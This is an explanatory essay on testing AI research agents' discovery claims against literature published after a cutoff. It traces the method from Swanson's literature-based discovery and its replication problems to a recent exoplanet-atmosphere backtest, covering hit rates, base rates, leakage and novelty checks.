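# Testing AI research agents' discovery claims against literature published after a cutoff

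## What the test is and what it is meant to settle

An AI research agent is a system built on a language model that reads scientific literature, proposes hypotheses and sometimes runs analyses, with little human help. In their survey *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) count only systems that choose their own next step within at least one stage of research, which excludes a chatbot that a scientist steers prompt by prompt. Some developers say that their systems carry out the whole cycle of discovery, from picking the problem to writing up the result. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) disputes this and argues that the systems are useful as collaborators, with human scientists keeping part of the work.

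A discovery claim is a statement that an agent has found something nobody knew before, for example that an existing drug works against a disease nobody had tried it on. To check such claims, an evaluator can give the agent only papers that existed on some past date, ask it for new insights, and count how many of those insights later papers confirm. Researchers call this time slicing. The method predates language models and comes from literature-based discovery, a field that looks for unnoticed connections between separate papers. The information scientist Don Swanson began the field in 1986, and its practitioners have often overstated their success.

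### Why opinions don't settle it

Some claims can be checked without waiting for later literature. If an agent produces a formal proof of a theorem, a proof assistant such as Lean (a program that checks every step) can accept or reject it immediately. Ding and colleagues treat this as the purest case of a checkable claim. The claim that a drug helps with a disease can't be checked this way. The experiment may take years, so evaluators usually rely on someone's opinion of how good the idea looks.

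Experts, the obvious people to ask whether a research idea is novel, don't agree with each other very much. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (2026) reanalyses expert ratings of 98 research proposals, half written by people and half by AI. Most proposals had only two ratings. The researchers split each proposal's ratings into two groups at random, two thousand times, and compared how the two groups ranked the proposals for novelty. The average correlation was 0.26, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation. A standard correction for having so few ratings raises this to about 0.42, with an interval from 0.11 to 0.61. So if a developer reports that experts found an agent's ideas novel, that result depends a lot on which experts rated them.

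Experts' judgments also reflect their tastes. Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate hypotheses that language models had written about puzzles in the scientists' own recent papers. The scientists were more willing to adopt hypotheses that resembled their own, even though they rated those hypotheses as less novel.

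An idea can seem better before it is tried than after. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out ideas about language processing, 24 from an AI system and 19 from human experts, without telling them which were which. Reviewers then scored the finished projects. On a ten-point scale, scores for the AI ideas fell from 5.8 before the projects to 4.7 after for novelty, and from 6.0 to 4.1 for effectiveness, while scores for the human ideas barely changed on either measure. The AI ideas came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, so the size of the drop probably doesn't carry over to current agents. The study still gives reason to worry about ratings of untested ideas, because raters had preferred the AI ideas before anyone tried them.

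Language models cost less than human raters but are not obviously better. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) asked six models which of two research ideas was more novel. Telling a model that reviewers had found one idea in the pair novel and the other not could reverse its verdict on more than half of the pairs. Bao and colleagues compared three language-model raters with their scientists and found no correlation above 0.35 on any dimension. Some caution is needed with this last number, because if scientists agree so weakly among themselves, no rater could agree with them very strongly.

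There is also some evidence that the ideas language models find novel are less promising. In *HindSight*, Jiang (2026) ran a time-sliced test on machine learning ideas and had a language model rate the same ideas. Among 100 ideas from a system that looked up papers before proposing anything, those with higher novelty ratings tended to score lower against the later literature (a correlation of −0.29). Jiang concludes that language models overvalue ideas that merely sound novel. That may be right, but the scoring method could also explain the result, as Jiang partly concedes. Other people are unlikely to publish a really original idea within two and a half years, so it will score poorly on a test based on matching their papers.

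The remaining option is a success story, in which a developer picks an agent's best idea and shows that it worked. Si and colleagues complain that earlier projects carried out only one or two AI ideas, too few to support any statistical conclusion. Thilakaratne, Falkner and Atapattu (2019), in *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow*, describe the same problem in that field, where researchers test the most promising suggestion from the top of a system's list in the laboratory and leave the accuracy of the rest unknown. A reader who hears about one success can't tell how many ideas the agent produced.

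Mao (2026), in *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery*, calls expert scores, language-model scores and case studies subjective, and objects that no data could show any of them to be wrong. This slightly overstates the problem, because Si and colleagues did show that a set of ratings had been too generous, though it took their participants more than 4,000 hours of work. Time slicing is attractive because it relies on work that other scientists have already done.

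### The procedure

The test has seven steps.

1. Choose a cutoff. This is the date that splits the literature into an earlier and a later part. Mao recommends going back at least four years, so that scientists have had time to follow things up.
2. Withhold the later papers. The agent may use only what existed at the cutoff. *ForeSci* (2026), a test of how well agents judge where AI research is heading, works this way: each agent gets a collection of papers that stops at the cutoff, and only the evaluators can see the rest.
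3. Collect the predictions and freeze them. The evaluator fixes the full list, unchanged, before anyone looks at the later literature. Mao calls this the "load-bearing rule", because otherwise the wording drifts towards what the evaluator has since learned.
4. Build the answer key. This is the set of findings that appear in the later literature and do not appear in the earlier literature.
5. Count the hits. A hit is a prediction that matches an entry in the answer key. Often a language model, the judge model, decides what matches.
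6. Compare with the base rate, meaning how often random or trivial predictions succeed under the same scoring.
7. Check novelty. For each hit, someone searches the earlier literature to see whether the finding was there all along.

Thilakaratne and colleagues call time slicing the most objective way of evaluating literature-based discovery. The main reason is that every prediction counts, including the wrong ones. Someone still has to judge whether a paper matches a prediction, but that is a narrower question than whether an idea is good. The test is meant to settle whether an agent, working from the literature of a given date, can identify claims that later research will support, more often than a guesser would and before anyone else has made them.

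### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

Swanson's first case shows the kind of prediction this test was invented for. In Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels in the fingers clamp shut. Swanson, who was not a physician, went through the titles of papers on the syndrome and noticed that patients tend to have thick blood (high blood viscosity) and platelets that clump together easily. He then noticed in a separate set of papers that fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces both. Neither set of papers mentioned or cited the other. In 1986, Swanson combined these findings and proposed that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

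A link is a stated relation between two scientific concepts, such as a drug and a disease. Swanson put together two links that were already in print to get one that was not:

- A to B: Raynaud's syndrome goes with high blood viscosity.
- B to C: fish oil lowers blood viscosity.
- A to C: fish oil may help with Raynaud's syndrome.

This is the A-B-C pattern (some authors swap the letters A and C). It finds guesses but does not prove them. Many unrelated things share a B, especially if B is a word like "treatment" that appears throughout medicine. Swanson and his collaborator Neil Smalheiser ran into this problem when they wrote software to automate the method, and they gave it a list of several thousand words to ignore (Bekhuis, 2006, *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining*).

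The pattern can be used in open or closed search. In open search, the system is given only A, such as Raynaud's syndrome, and has to find both the intermediate B terms and the candidates for C, of which fish oil is one of perhaps very many. In closed search, the system is given both A and C. Someone already suspects that fish oil matters for Raynaud's and wants to know what might connect them, so the system only has to look for the B terms. A discovery claim is usually a claim to have found a new link between A and C. An open search produces that link, but a closed search starts from it, so a system running a closed search shouldn't get credit for finding it.

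Ralph Digiacomo, Joel Kremer and Dhiraj Shah of Albany Medical College then ran a clinical trial. They reported first results in April 1988 and published the full paper, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon*, in February 1989. They randomly gave 32 patients either fish oil or olive oil capsules, without patients or researchers knowing who had which, and timed how long it took for cold to bring on an attack. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs on its own, 5 of 11 on fish oil and 1 of 9 on olive oil stopped having attacks in the test altogether. Patients with secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies another illness, did not benefit.

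*Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources* (Swanson, 1989), a letter to a journal, cited the first report as support for the method as a whole. The report is some evidence for the method because Swanson had published the prediction before the trial results appeared, which is not true of most success stories. But the trial was small and supported the prediction for only one of the two forms of the syndrome, so whether it counts as a success depends on how the prediction is worded. More importantly, this is only one prediction, and judging the method would require knowing how many other A-to-C links it suggests and how many of those fail.

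### Counting hits

Suppose an agent predicts 100 new links between drugs and diseases. The later literature contains 240 new links of this kind, including 12 that the agent predicted. The evaluator also draws 100 random pairs from the same drugs and diseases, and 8 of them are among the 240.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | hits ÷ all predictions made | 12 ÷ 100 = 12% |
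| Recall | hits ÷ all entries in the answer key | 12 ÷ 240 = 5% |
| Base rate | hit rate of random or trivial predictions | 8 ÷ 100 = 8% |
| Lift | hit rate ÷ base rate | 12% ÷ 8% = 1.5 |

Computer scientists usually call the hit rate precision. An agent can raise its recall just by predicting more. If it predicts every possible pair, its recall will be 100% but its hit rate will normally be very low, so neither number means much alone.

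The hit rate also means little without the base rate. A hit rate of 12% would be impressive if random pairs came true 0.1% of the time, a lift of 120, but no better than chance if they came true 12% of the time. A lift of 1.5 from only 100 predictions is weak evidence of skill. Even if the true base rate is exactly 8%, random guessing would produce 12 or more hits about one time in ten.

### Three doubts about a good score

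Even if an agent makes thousands of predictions and achieves a high lift, it may have seen the answers, the answers may have been easy, or they may already have been known.

The worry about having seen the answer hardly arose for Swanson, who published before the trial's results existed. It is serious for a language model. Keeping later papers off an agent's reading list does nothing about papers the model absorbed in training, a warning that *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026) attaches to its own test. Any route by which later information reaches the agent is called leakage, and it is easy to get wrong. Jiang set the cutoff at June 2023 and used a model whose knowledge ran to December 2023, describing the six months in between as a safety margin. The margin points the wrong way. The model could have read half a year of the papers that Jiang then used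 to score it. (The other two years of the scoring period were out of its reach, and both of the systems that Jiang compared ran on the same model, so the comparison between them may survive.)

In any busy field, an agent can score well with easy answers. Mao filled question templates with the headline results of randomly chosen astronomy papers, and later papers had engaged with 73% of the resulting questions, according to a judge model. An agent's score of 80% on that measure would sound impressive without the random figure. Comparing an agent's predictions with random ones helps, but an agent can beat those and still tell specialists nothing new, for instance by pairing each drug with a close relative of a disease it already treats.

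It can be hard to decide whether an answer was already known, because "known" comes in degrees. Swanson's second famous link connected magnesium deficiency with migraine. Michael Nielsen writes in *Reinventing Discovery*, in a passage quoted in *The promise of connected science*, that a few earlier papers had suggested the connection, mostly in passing, and that most scientists had ignored them. Nielsen still credits Swanson with making the case strong enough that trials followed. An evaluator would have to reject this link if any earlier mention makes a link known, but would keep it if a link counts as known only once specialists take it seriously.

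## What literature-based discovery learned from testing its own claims

Fish oil for Raynaud's was one success, and nearly all the researchers who later wrote software to find similar links tested their programs by replicating known discoveries. They gave a program the papers published before one of Swanson's discoveries and declared success if Swanson's link appeared in the output. Bekhuis thinks Gordon and Lindsay probably started the practice in 1996, along with Swanson and Smalheiser, and describes the researchers who followed as "perhaps too respectful" of Swanson's methods.

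The test is easy to set up. As Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt (2008), in *Evaluation of Literature-Based Discovery Systems*, point out, each of Swanson's papers supplies a cutoff date, a right answer and a list of the intermediate terms. But there were few discoveries to repeat. The usual stock was six medical links that Swanson and Smalheiser had published:

- Raynaud's disease and fish oil
- migraine and magnesium
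- Alzheimer's disease and estrogen
- Alzheimer's disease and indomethacin, an anti-inflammatory drug
- somatomedin C, a growth factor, and arginine, an amino acid
- schizophrenia and an enzyme called calcium-independent phospholipase A2

The most extensive replication that Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt found, by Padmini Srinivasan in 2004, covered five of these. The others covered one or two.

### Why replication makes systems look better than they are

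A program can pass a replication test by including the right answer in a long list of candidates. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt's system, LitLinker, found magnesium when they gave it migraine as a starting topic, but it also returned 544 other candidates. *Literature-Related Discovery* (Kostoff, Block and colleagues, 2007) reports that when Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt later scored LitLinker's migraine suggestions against 21 months of newer papers, only about 2.5% came true, a rate the replication could not have shown.

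A system may also rank the right answer far down its list. Wren (2004), in *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships*, ranked candidates by how many intermediate terms they shared with the disease. Fish oil for Raynaud's, the idea that started the field, came 1,025th, and magnesium for migraine came 166th. A more elaborate statistical measure ranked them even lower, at 1,512th and 458th. Wren objects to treating Swanson's choices as the correct answers, and doesn't conclude that the rankings were bad. He adds that Swanson hadn't found these links by open search. If he's right, replication tests can wrongly fail good systems as well as wrongly pass bad ones.

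Another problem is that the evaluators know what they are looking for. Kostoff and colleagues reviewed the early replications and found several places where this seems to have mattered. Gordon and Lindsay counted terms in the Raynaud's papers and chose to follow up blood viscosity, which ranked high but not first, although other terms were equally good candidates. They then found fish oil among many possible treatments and wrote, "We have thus replicated Swanson's finding." In 2001, a team led by Marc Weeber started from Swanson's own intermediate terms, which avoided much of the difficulty. Fish oil still didn't stand out in their ranking, but they thought an expert would notice it.

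A researcher who knows that magnesium is the answer can, without being dishonest, adjust a program's settings until magnesium appears, and may never learn that the same settings work badly for other diseases. Moreau (2023), in *Literature-based discovery*, compares the situation with clinical trials in which neither patients nor researchers know who received the drug, so their hopes can't affect the result. Moreau also notes that Swanson had both Raynaud's and migraine, and asks how far this personal interest, rather than the method, led him to the two links that other researchers then used as targets.

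### Replicating seven discoveries

Preiss and Stevenson (2017), in *Quantifying and filtering knowledge generated by literature based discovery*, replicated all six of the usual links and a seventh, between magnesium deficiency and neurologic disease. Their system uses short statements such as "drug X treats disease Y", which a program called SemRep extracts from Medline, the main database of medical papers. It stores these in a grid, M, with a row and a column for every concept and a positive number wherever a statement relates two concepts. Multiplying the grid by itself gives M², which has a positive number wherever two concepts share at least one neighbour. Removing the pairs that already have a direct relation leaves those connected only through an intermediate term, the A-to-C links of Swanson's pattern.

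Most pairs of this kind are useless, so Preiss and Stevenson tried several filters. The mildest merges synonyms. A stricter one also removes 70 types of concept that an expert thought unlikely to matter. Another keeps only five broad categories, such as drugs and disorders. The last removes the 70 types and also cuts the connection between any two concepts that each have very many connections. The table gives the number of intermediate terms that remained for each discovery. A zero means the system no longer finds the link.

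| Discovery | Papers removed beforehand | Synonyms merged | 70 types removed | Five categories only | Busy connections cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Migraine – magnesium | 0 | 76 | 58 | 0 | 47 |
| Raynaud's – fish oil | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Somatomedin C – arginine | 27 | 221 | 157 | 0 | 114 |
| Magnesium deficiency – neurologic disease | 0 | 97 | 57 | 1 | 38 |
| Alzheimer's – estrogen | 25 | 485 | 362 | 1 | 0 |
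| Schizophrenia – phospholipase A2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alzheimer's – indomethacin | 6 | 356 | 258 | 0 | 0 |

After synonyms were merged, the two terms linking Raynaud's to fish oil were "operating theatre" and "set of teeth". Earlier researchers would have counted this version of the system as replicating Swanson's discovery, because it starts from Raynaud's and arrives at fish oil. Most of the stricter filters removed these irrelevant terms, and the link along with them. Preiss and Stevenson blame the language processing. The medical thesaurus they used lists Raynaud disease and Raynaud phenomenon as separate concepts, and SemRep failed to extract some of the statements that the link needs. Neither this failure nor a success that relied on terms like "operating theatre" is strong evidence about Swanson's idea.

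The last column shows the problem with replication as a test most clearly. Cutting the busy connections loses four of the seven discoveries, including both Alzheimer's links, so a developer who chose filters by replication would have rejected this one. Yet it gave the best balance of hit rate and recall when Preiss and Stevenson ran a time-sliced test on the same system.

Before testing, Preiss and Stevenson removed earlier papers that directly connected the two concepts in four of the seven target pairs, including 27 papers for somatomedin C and arginine and 25 for Alzheimer's and estrogen. They suggest that the original researchers might have been looking for alternatives to a known treatment, or might have inspected the papers and decided that the two concepts merely appeared together. Either reason could be legitimate. But a system that proposes only unconnected pairs could not propose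 these four unless someone who already knew the answer first deleted the papers connecting them.

For links that disappeared, Preiss and Stevenson also tried chains with two intermediate terms. This recovered the fish oil link, partly through blood viscosity, the connection Swanson had made. But even after the removal of the 70 types, fish oil had 510 chains, and Alzheimer's and estrogen had 217,834. With so many chains, it is not surprising to find a sensible one. Schizophrenia and its enzyme had only nine, all running through parathyroid hormone. Preiss and Stevenson judge all nine worth considering because the hormone raises calcium in the blood. This seems a weak reason, given that the enzyme is named for not needing calcium, and I doubt anyone would have found it persuasive without knowing where the chain was supposed to end.

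### Discoveries that were already in print

Ronald Kostoff, who worked at the US Office of Naval Research, thought the field had a more basic problem because many of its discoveries weren't new. In a 2007 letter to a journal, he examined three discoveries that the LitLinker team had published the year before, one each for Alzheimer's, migraine and schizophrenia. The team had used papers from before January 2004. Kostoff searched older publications for the same ideas, using the team's own words. *Where is the Discovery in Literature-Based Discovery?* (Kostoff, 2008) reports several earlier references for Alzheimer's and for migraine, and an earlier patent for schizophrenia.

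He gives more detail about a separate set of three claims. In 2004, Srinivasan and colleagues had suggested that curcumin, an ingredient of turmeric, might help with three groups of illnesses. They had collected their data in November 2003. Kostoff found all three ideas in earlier work:

- Multiple sclerosis: Natarajan and Bright had linked curcumin to its treatment in June 2002.
- Inflammatory bowel disease: Sugimoto and colleagues had proposed curcumin as a possible treatment in December 2002.
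- Eye disease: Okamoto and colleagues had suggested it for diabetic retinopathy in 2002, a patent application from 2001 linked it to glaucoma, and herbal eye drops containing it had existed since at least the 1990s.

The software missed these because it used the subject headings that human indexers assign to each paper in Medline, not the papers' text, and indexers leave things out. A missing heading does little harm for most purposes, but here a single missed paper can make an old idea look like a discovery.

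Kostoff even doubts that Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's was a discovery. Woodcock and colleagues had already published "Beneficial effect of fish oil on blood viscosity in peripheral vascular disease" in 1984. It doesn't mention Raynaud's, but doctors commonly class Raynaud's as a peripheral vascular disease. So whether Swanson made a discovery depends on how broadly one defines the Raynaud's literature.

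Kostoff wants researchers to take four steps before they announce a potential discovery:

1. Search the research literature on the problem, at least in Medline and the Science Citation Index, for any mention of the proposed solution.
2. Check the papers that cite the work on the proposed solution, in case their authors had already made the connection.
3. Search the patents.
4. Ask experts on the problem whether they have seen the idea before, and experts on the solution whether it could carry over.

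One purpose of the last step is to catch ideas that are new because they're bad. Two literatures may be separate because nobody has thought of joining them, or because people have thought of it and seen no point. For example, Hristovski and colleagues noticed similarities between Huntington's disease and diabetes, and suggested insulin as a treatment for Huntington's. An expert told Kostoff that Huntington's involves a problem with releasing insulin rather than a shortage of it, so there was no reason to expect the treatment to work.

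Pratt and Yetisgen-Yildiz (2007), in *Response to "Validating discovery in literature-based discovery"*, answered the criticism of LitLinker. By Kostoff and colleagues' account, they called the patent search too harsh because systems like theirs read only Medline. This is a reasonable defence of how well the software did with the data it had, but a less convincing defence of the word "discovery", which implies that nobody already knew the finding. It also applies to only one of the three examples, because the evidence against the other two didn't depend on patents. Kostoff and colleagues say they would have objected much less to a claim of "no prior art based on Medline search only".

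Kostoff's group had a rival method, so he was not a neutral critic. They said it had produced about 130 potential discoveries for Raynaud's alone. Their list includes fish oil, which the same report calls an incremental discovery at best. Their four steps mostly test whether an idea is new, so finding out whether it is true would still take experiments.

Smalheiser, Hahn-Powell and colleagues give a more favourable account of the field in an essay for the OECD. They count roughly 25 specific hypotheses published by a few groups, and say that experiments have confirmed some of them. They also credit the field with the strategy behind drug repurposing, the search for new uses for existing drugs. On novelty, they argue that the real aim is to find hypotheses that specialists consider interesting and worth studying, and that an old, neglected finding can be good raw material. This is a fair reply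 to the strictest reading of Kostoff, under which any earlier mention disqualifies an idea. But 25 hypotheses is not many for a field that began in 1986, and we can't calculate a hit rate from the statement that "some" were confirmed.

### From replication to time slicing

In 2001, Hristovski and colleagues ran their system, BITOLA, on papers about multiple sclerosis from 1990 to 1995 and checked all of its suggestions against papers from 1996 to 1999. They used only a small part of the medical literature and didn't compare BITOLA with any other system, but they could calculate a hit rate and recall, which replication doesn't provide.

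Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt did the same on a larger scale. Their first test of LitLinker covered three diseases, with hit rates of about 6% for Alzheimer's, 2.5% for migraine and 7.5% for schizophrenia. In a later test they picked ten diseases at random, made predictions from all the literature published before 2004, and scored them against the next 31 months of publications. They ran two ways of choosing links inside the same system to compare them directly with each other and with random guessing. *A new evaluation methodology for literature-based discovery systems* (2009) describes the general procedure.

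This test fixed most of the problems with replication. Random selection stops researchers from picking a disease that suits their system, and there are too many answers to tune for one by one. Wrong predictions lower the score, so two systems that both find magnesium can score differently. Yetisgen-Yildiz and Pratt acknowledge that the hit rate is a minimum, because some predictions will come true after the scoring period ends. They also acknowledge that the test ignores the intermediate terms, so a system could get credit for a right answer it reached through an irrelevant term such as "operating theatre".

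Time slicing didn't solve the problem Kostoff raised, since the three LitLinker examples he criticised came from a paper that used it. The team tried to exclude links already present in the earlier papers, but they looked for them in the subject headings, which could omit them. A link that the indexers had overlooked could therefore enter the answer key as new.

More than twenty years after the BITOLA test, Moreau describes the field as "built on sand". Replication on a handful of famous cases was still the most common evaluation method. Moreau blames journals for accepting any evaluation that an earlier reputable paper had used, and notes that nobody would treat a clinical study of a few patients as conclusive. He wants journals to require time slicing for now, although he considers it unfit for purpose in the long run because most of the links in its answer keys are not real discoveries.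 He also wants researchers to agree on what a discovery is and to build large shared test sets. Cuffy and McInnes (2025) still test a system by replication in closed search.

### What carries over to AI agents

A developer who shows that an AI agent can rediscover a famous result is repeating Gordon and Lindsay's test, and the same questions apply: how many other ideas the agent produced, who chose the target, and whether anyone adjusted the prompts after seeing the first results. If the developer can't answer them, the rediscovery is weak evidence about the agent's other suggestions. Kostoff's complaint also applies, because an agent that searches for earlier work in its own vocabulary can miss the same idea in different words. A claim of novelty should therefore come with a list of the searches and how they were done.

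The comparison is less exact for the systems' output. The older programs returned pairs of terms, which don't specify whether a drug helps or harms. Wren and colleagues' program, for example, linked the antipsychotic chlorpromazine to cardiac hypertrophy, an enlargement of the heart. The drug did reduce the condition in mice, but Kostoff suspects that the program ranked the link highly because so many papers report the drug's harmful effects on the heart. An agent can write a full hypothesis, with a direction of effect, a mechanism and a group of patients. Such a hypothesis can be wrong in more ways, so it means more when later papers support all of it. It is also much harder to score, because deciding whether a paper supports a paragraph of argument takes judgment, while a computer can check whether two terms appear together.

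The bigger difference is leakage. Gordon and Lindsay's program contained no information about fish oil beyond the papers they gave it, so any hindsight had to come from the researchers. Even the older tests had some leakage. One of Preiss and Stevenson's filters used a list of overused terms drawn from papers up to 2000, although several of their targets date from the 1980s and 1990s. That list reveals very little, though, whereas a current language model could probably produce the answer "fish oil" from its training data alone.

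## A complete test from start to finish: astronomy questions scored on later papers

Mao's astronomy test from August 2026 tries to separate leakage from foresight. It is a good example to follow step by step because Mao, an independent researcher, released the questions, search records and labels, and reported several results that count against the test.

The subject is the atmospheres of exoplanets, planets that orbit other stars. Mao chose it partly because the James Webb Space Telescope, launched in December 2021, began sending data in the middle of the scoring period, so later papers could settle questions that nobody could have settled at the cutoff. Later papers would probably settle fewer questions in a field without a new telescope, and Mao tested only this field.

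### How the test works

The cutoff is 31 December 2020. Mao built two collections from NASA's database of astronomy papers, one of 2,512 papers from 2015 to 2020 for writing questions and one of 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026 for scoring them. Every question must cite the earlier papers it is based on, and a script rejects any question that cites anything published after the cutoff.

Once the list is frozen, software converts each question, and the title and abstract of every later paper, into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The eight papers closest to each question become its candidates. The judge model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, reads the question and the eight abstracts and assigns two labels, one for what happened to the question and one for what happened to its premise. It can cite only those eight papers, and under its instructions, sharing a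 topic with the question is not enough.

| Label | Applies to | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | question | later papers substantially settle it |
| Partially addressed | question | relevant progress, but the core is unresolved |
| Posed but open | question | other researchers ask the same thing without resolving it |
| Not addressed | question | no meaningful follow-up |
| Supported | premise | later evidence confirms it |
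| Refuted | premise | later evidence shows it to be false |
| Weakened | premise | later evidence casts substantial doubt on it |
| Still plausible | premise | nobody tested it directly |
| Not applicable | premise | the question has no contestable premise |

Mao calls a question "engaged" if it gets any label except "not addressed". The answer and the premise get separate labels because researchers sometimes settle a question by showing that it rested on a mistake. Such a question counts as answered and its premise as refuted, which Mao treats as the best possible result.

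Unlike the tests of literature-based discovery, this test has no answer key drawn up in advance and can't measure recall. The judge looks for an answer to each question separately, so nobody has counted the questions that later papers answered but no system proposed.

The other, more important difference is that the systems submit questions rather than links. A prediction that a planet has ammonia is wrong if the planet turns out to have none, but a question about whether it has ammonia scores either way. A high score therefore means that a system picked out questions that researchers would go on to study or settle. It doesn't mean that the system correctly predicted what they would find, which a discovery claim requires.

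### The water on HD 209458 b

The first run used ten questions from an "evidence-graph" system, software that extracts claims from papers and looks for those that conflict or rest on a single dataset. Later papers took up all ten questions, answering two, partially addressing seven and leaving one open. They also refuted one of the questions' premises.

That premise concerned HD 209458 b, a hot gas giant. When the planet passes in front of its star, some starlight filters through the edge of its atmosphere, where water vapour absorbs particular wavelengths. If the water signal is weak, the planet may have little water, or clouds may be hiding it. MacDonald and Madhusudhan (2017), in *HD 209458b in New Light*, fitted models with patchy clouds to data from the Hubble Space Telescope. Their preferred model had only 5 to 15 water molecules per million, about 1–3% of what an atmosphere with the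 Sun's mix of elements would contain. The frozen question was whether this low figure was real or came from the assumptions of the analysis, and the proposed test was to compare independent analyses of the same data and of new data.

According to Mao, three later analyses did this, and all found a roughly solar amount of water. The descriptions fit three papers from 2025, but those papers agree less closely than Mao says.

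*Osiris revisited* (Bachmann, Kreidberg and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest support. It reprocessed the original Hubble observations, added Webb data and found 0.95 times the solar amount. *The watery atmosphere of HD 209458 b* (Finnerty, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) also found plenty of water, at least about 800 molecules per million, using new observations from the Keck telescope. However, those observations were of the planet's day side, while the 2017 figure was for the boundary between day and night.

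*A Detailed Investigation of HD 209458 b HST & JWST Transmission Spectra* (Verma, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) is the awkward case. When Verma and colleagues required the gases to be in chemical equilibrium, they found a solar composition, with about 450 water molecules per million. When they let the amount of each gas vary freely, they found about 30 per million, and this version fitted the data slightly better. They conclude that the choice of method can change the answer. This is good evidence that the low figure depends on assumptions, but not that it is false. A careful reader could reasonably have picked "weakened" instead of "refuted".

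The question was not new in 2020 either. *No Thermal Inversion and a Solar Water Abundance* (Line, 2016) had already reported a composition consistent with solar from the planet's day side, though with a very wide range. MacDonald and Madhusudhan called the issue "unsettled" and reviewed the conflicting results. Bachmann and colleagues list several more papers on each side from before the cutoff. The system still did well to find a live dispute.

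Human editors who knew the later literature also reworded the question before it was frozen. It originally took the low water figure for granted, and they changed it to ask whether the figure reflected a real property or an artifact. Mao says the refutation could not have been recorded without this change. Mao published a log of the edits and argues that this one didn't build the answer into the question. That may be true, but editors who know how a dispute ended can't easily forget it while deciding which questions need fixing. When collecting the later papers, Mao also added searches for five planetary systems that appear in the ten questions, including HD 209458. These searches make the test less likely to miss a relevant paper, but Mao added none for the rival AI systems' questions.

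### From ten questions to 125

Ten hits out of ten sounds conclusive, but the 95% interval for the true rate runs from 69% to 100%. Mao had also run ten questions from each of four simple rivals, and then scaled these up to 125 questions each, with the same cutoff and larger collections (4,040 earlier papers and 5,754 later ones). The rivals were:

- random templates, which take the headline result of a random paper and ask whether it holds up
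- a model alone, where GPT-4.1 reads a sample of earlier abstracts and proposes the most valuable open questions
- citation leaders, which use templates like the random ones but start from the most-cited papers
- review questions, which copy the open questions that authors of review articles had already written down (there were only 49 of these)

Mao then added two systems that start from contradictions between papers. A simple program without a language model looks for two abstracts that disagree about the same planet or star, such as one that reports detecting ammonia and another that reports finding none. Either a fixed template or GPT-4.1 then turns the pair into a question.

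| Source of the questions | Number | Engaged | Answered | Premise refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random templates | 125 | 73% | 11% | 0% |
| Model alone | 125 | 96% | 15% | 0% |
| Review questions | 49 | 92% | 22% | 0% |
| Citation leaders | 125 | 87% | 26% | 3% |
| Contradictions, worded by template | 125 | 77% | 25% | 2% |
| Contradictions, worded by model | 125 | 74% | 39% | 13% |

The model alone ranks first on engagement but is barely ahead of random templates on answers. Its questions were broad, and only 5% named a particular planet or star, compared with 95% of those the same model wrote from contradictions. Almost any paper on exoplanet atmospheres makes some progress on a general question about them, but no paper settles it. Ranking the systems by engagement alone would nearly reverse their order on answers.

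Several conclusions from the ten-question run did not hold with 125 questions. Mao had concluded that engagement could separate random templates from the other systems but could not separate those systems from one another, since they all scored between 90% and 100%. In the larger run, the citation leaders scored clearly below the model alone. Later papers had answered none of the ten random questions, which made any answer look like a sign of skill, but they answered 11% of the random questions in the larger run. The rate for the model's questions rose from zero to 15%, which is statistically indistinguishable from the random rate.

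The evidence-graph system was also no longer the only one whose questions led to a refuted premise. The citation leaders had four, including the low water figure for HD 209458 b, which Mao had presented as the highlight of the first run. So a template that asks whether a famous result is right could find the same case when applied to enough famous results. The template had a somewhat unfair advantage, because Mao ranked papers by current citation counts, which include citations from after the cutoff, and a paper that starts a big controversy collects many of those.

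The evidence-graph system never had a larger run. People have to review the claims and relations it uses, and its released version has only 37 claims and 16 relations. Its 10% refutation rate represents one question out of ten. Mao calculates that reliably distinguishing this rate from the citation leaders' 3% would require about 209 questions per system, and that with only ten questions, the test had roughly a 12% chance of detecting such a difference.

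Scores also depend on the collection of later papers. When Mao rescored the original ten questions on the larger collection, four labels changed. One question went from "engaged" to "not addressed" because other papers had pushed the ones that engaged it out of the top eight, though those papers were still in the collection. A rate from one collection therefore can't be compared directly with a rate from another.

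### Memory or foresight

GPT-4.1's training data runs to June 2024, so it could have reproduced developments from 2021 to 2024 from that data instead of predicting them. Mao examines this leakage by changing one part of the system at a time and comparing the scores. Three of the systems in the table allow this comparison: the model alone, structure plus model (contradictions worded by GPT-4.1) and structure only (contradictions worded by a template).

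The model alone and structure plus model both use GPT-4.1, with the same memory, so memory alone can't explain why later papers answered 15% of the questions in one set and 39% in the other. It could still have contributed. When GPT-4.1 is given two papers that disagree about a planet, its memory may include which one turned out to be right, and it may word the question accordingly.

The structure-only method rules out memory in the question-writer, because neither the program nor the template was trained on any text. Later papers answered 25% of its questions, against 11% of the random ones. This suggests that contradictions in the older literature point towards what researchers will settle next. Mao also says that the structure-only method beats the model alone, but the difference between 25% and 15% could easily be chance (p = 0.08).

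The structure-plus-model and structure-only conditions start from the same contradictions and differ only in how the questions are worded. With GPT-4.1's wording, the answered rate rose from 25% to 39%, and the share of refuted premises rose from 2% to 13%. Only the second increase remains significant after correcting for the roughly twenty significance tests in the paper. Mao thinks the model makes a real contribution by turning a vague conflict into a question specific enough to settle. But the disputes and the later literature were the same in both conditions. If rewording alone can raise the share of refuted premises this much, the score partly measures how well the wording suits the search and the judge.

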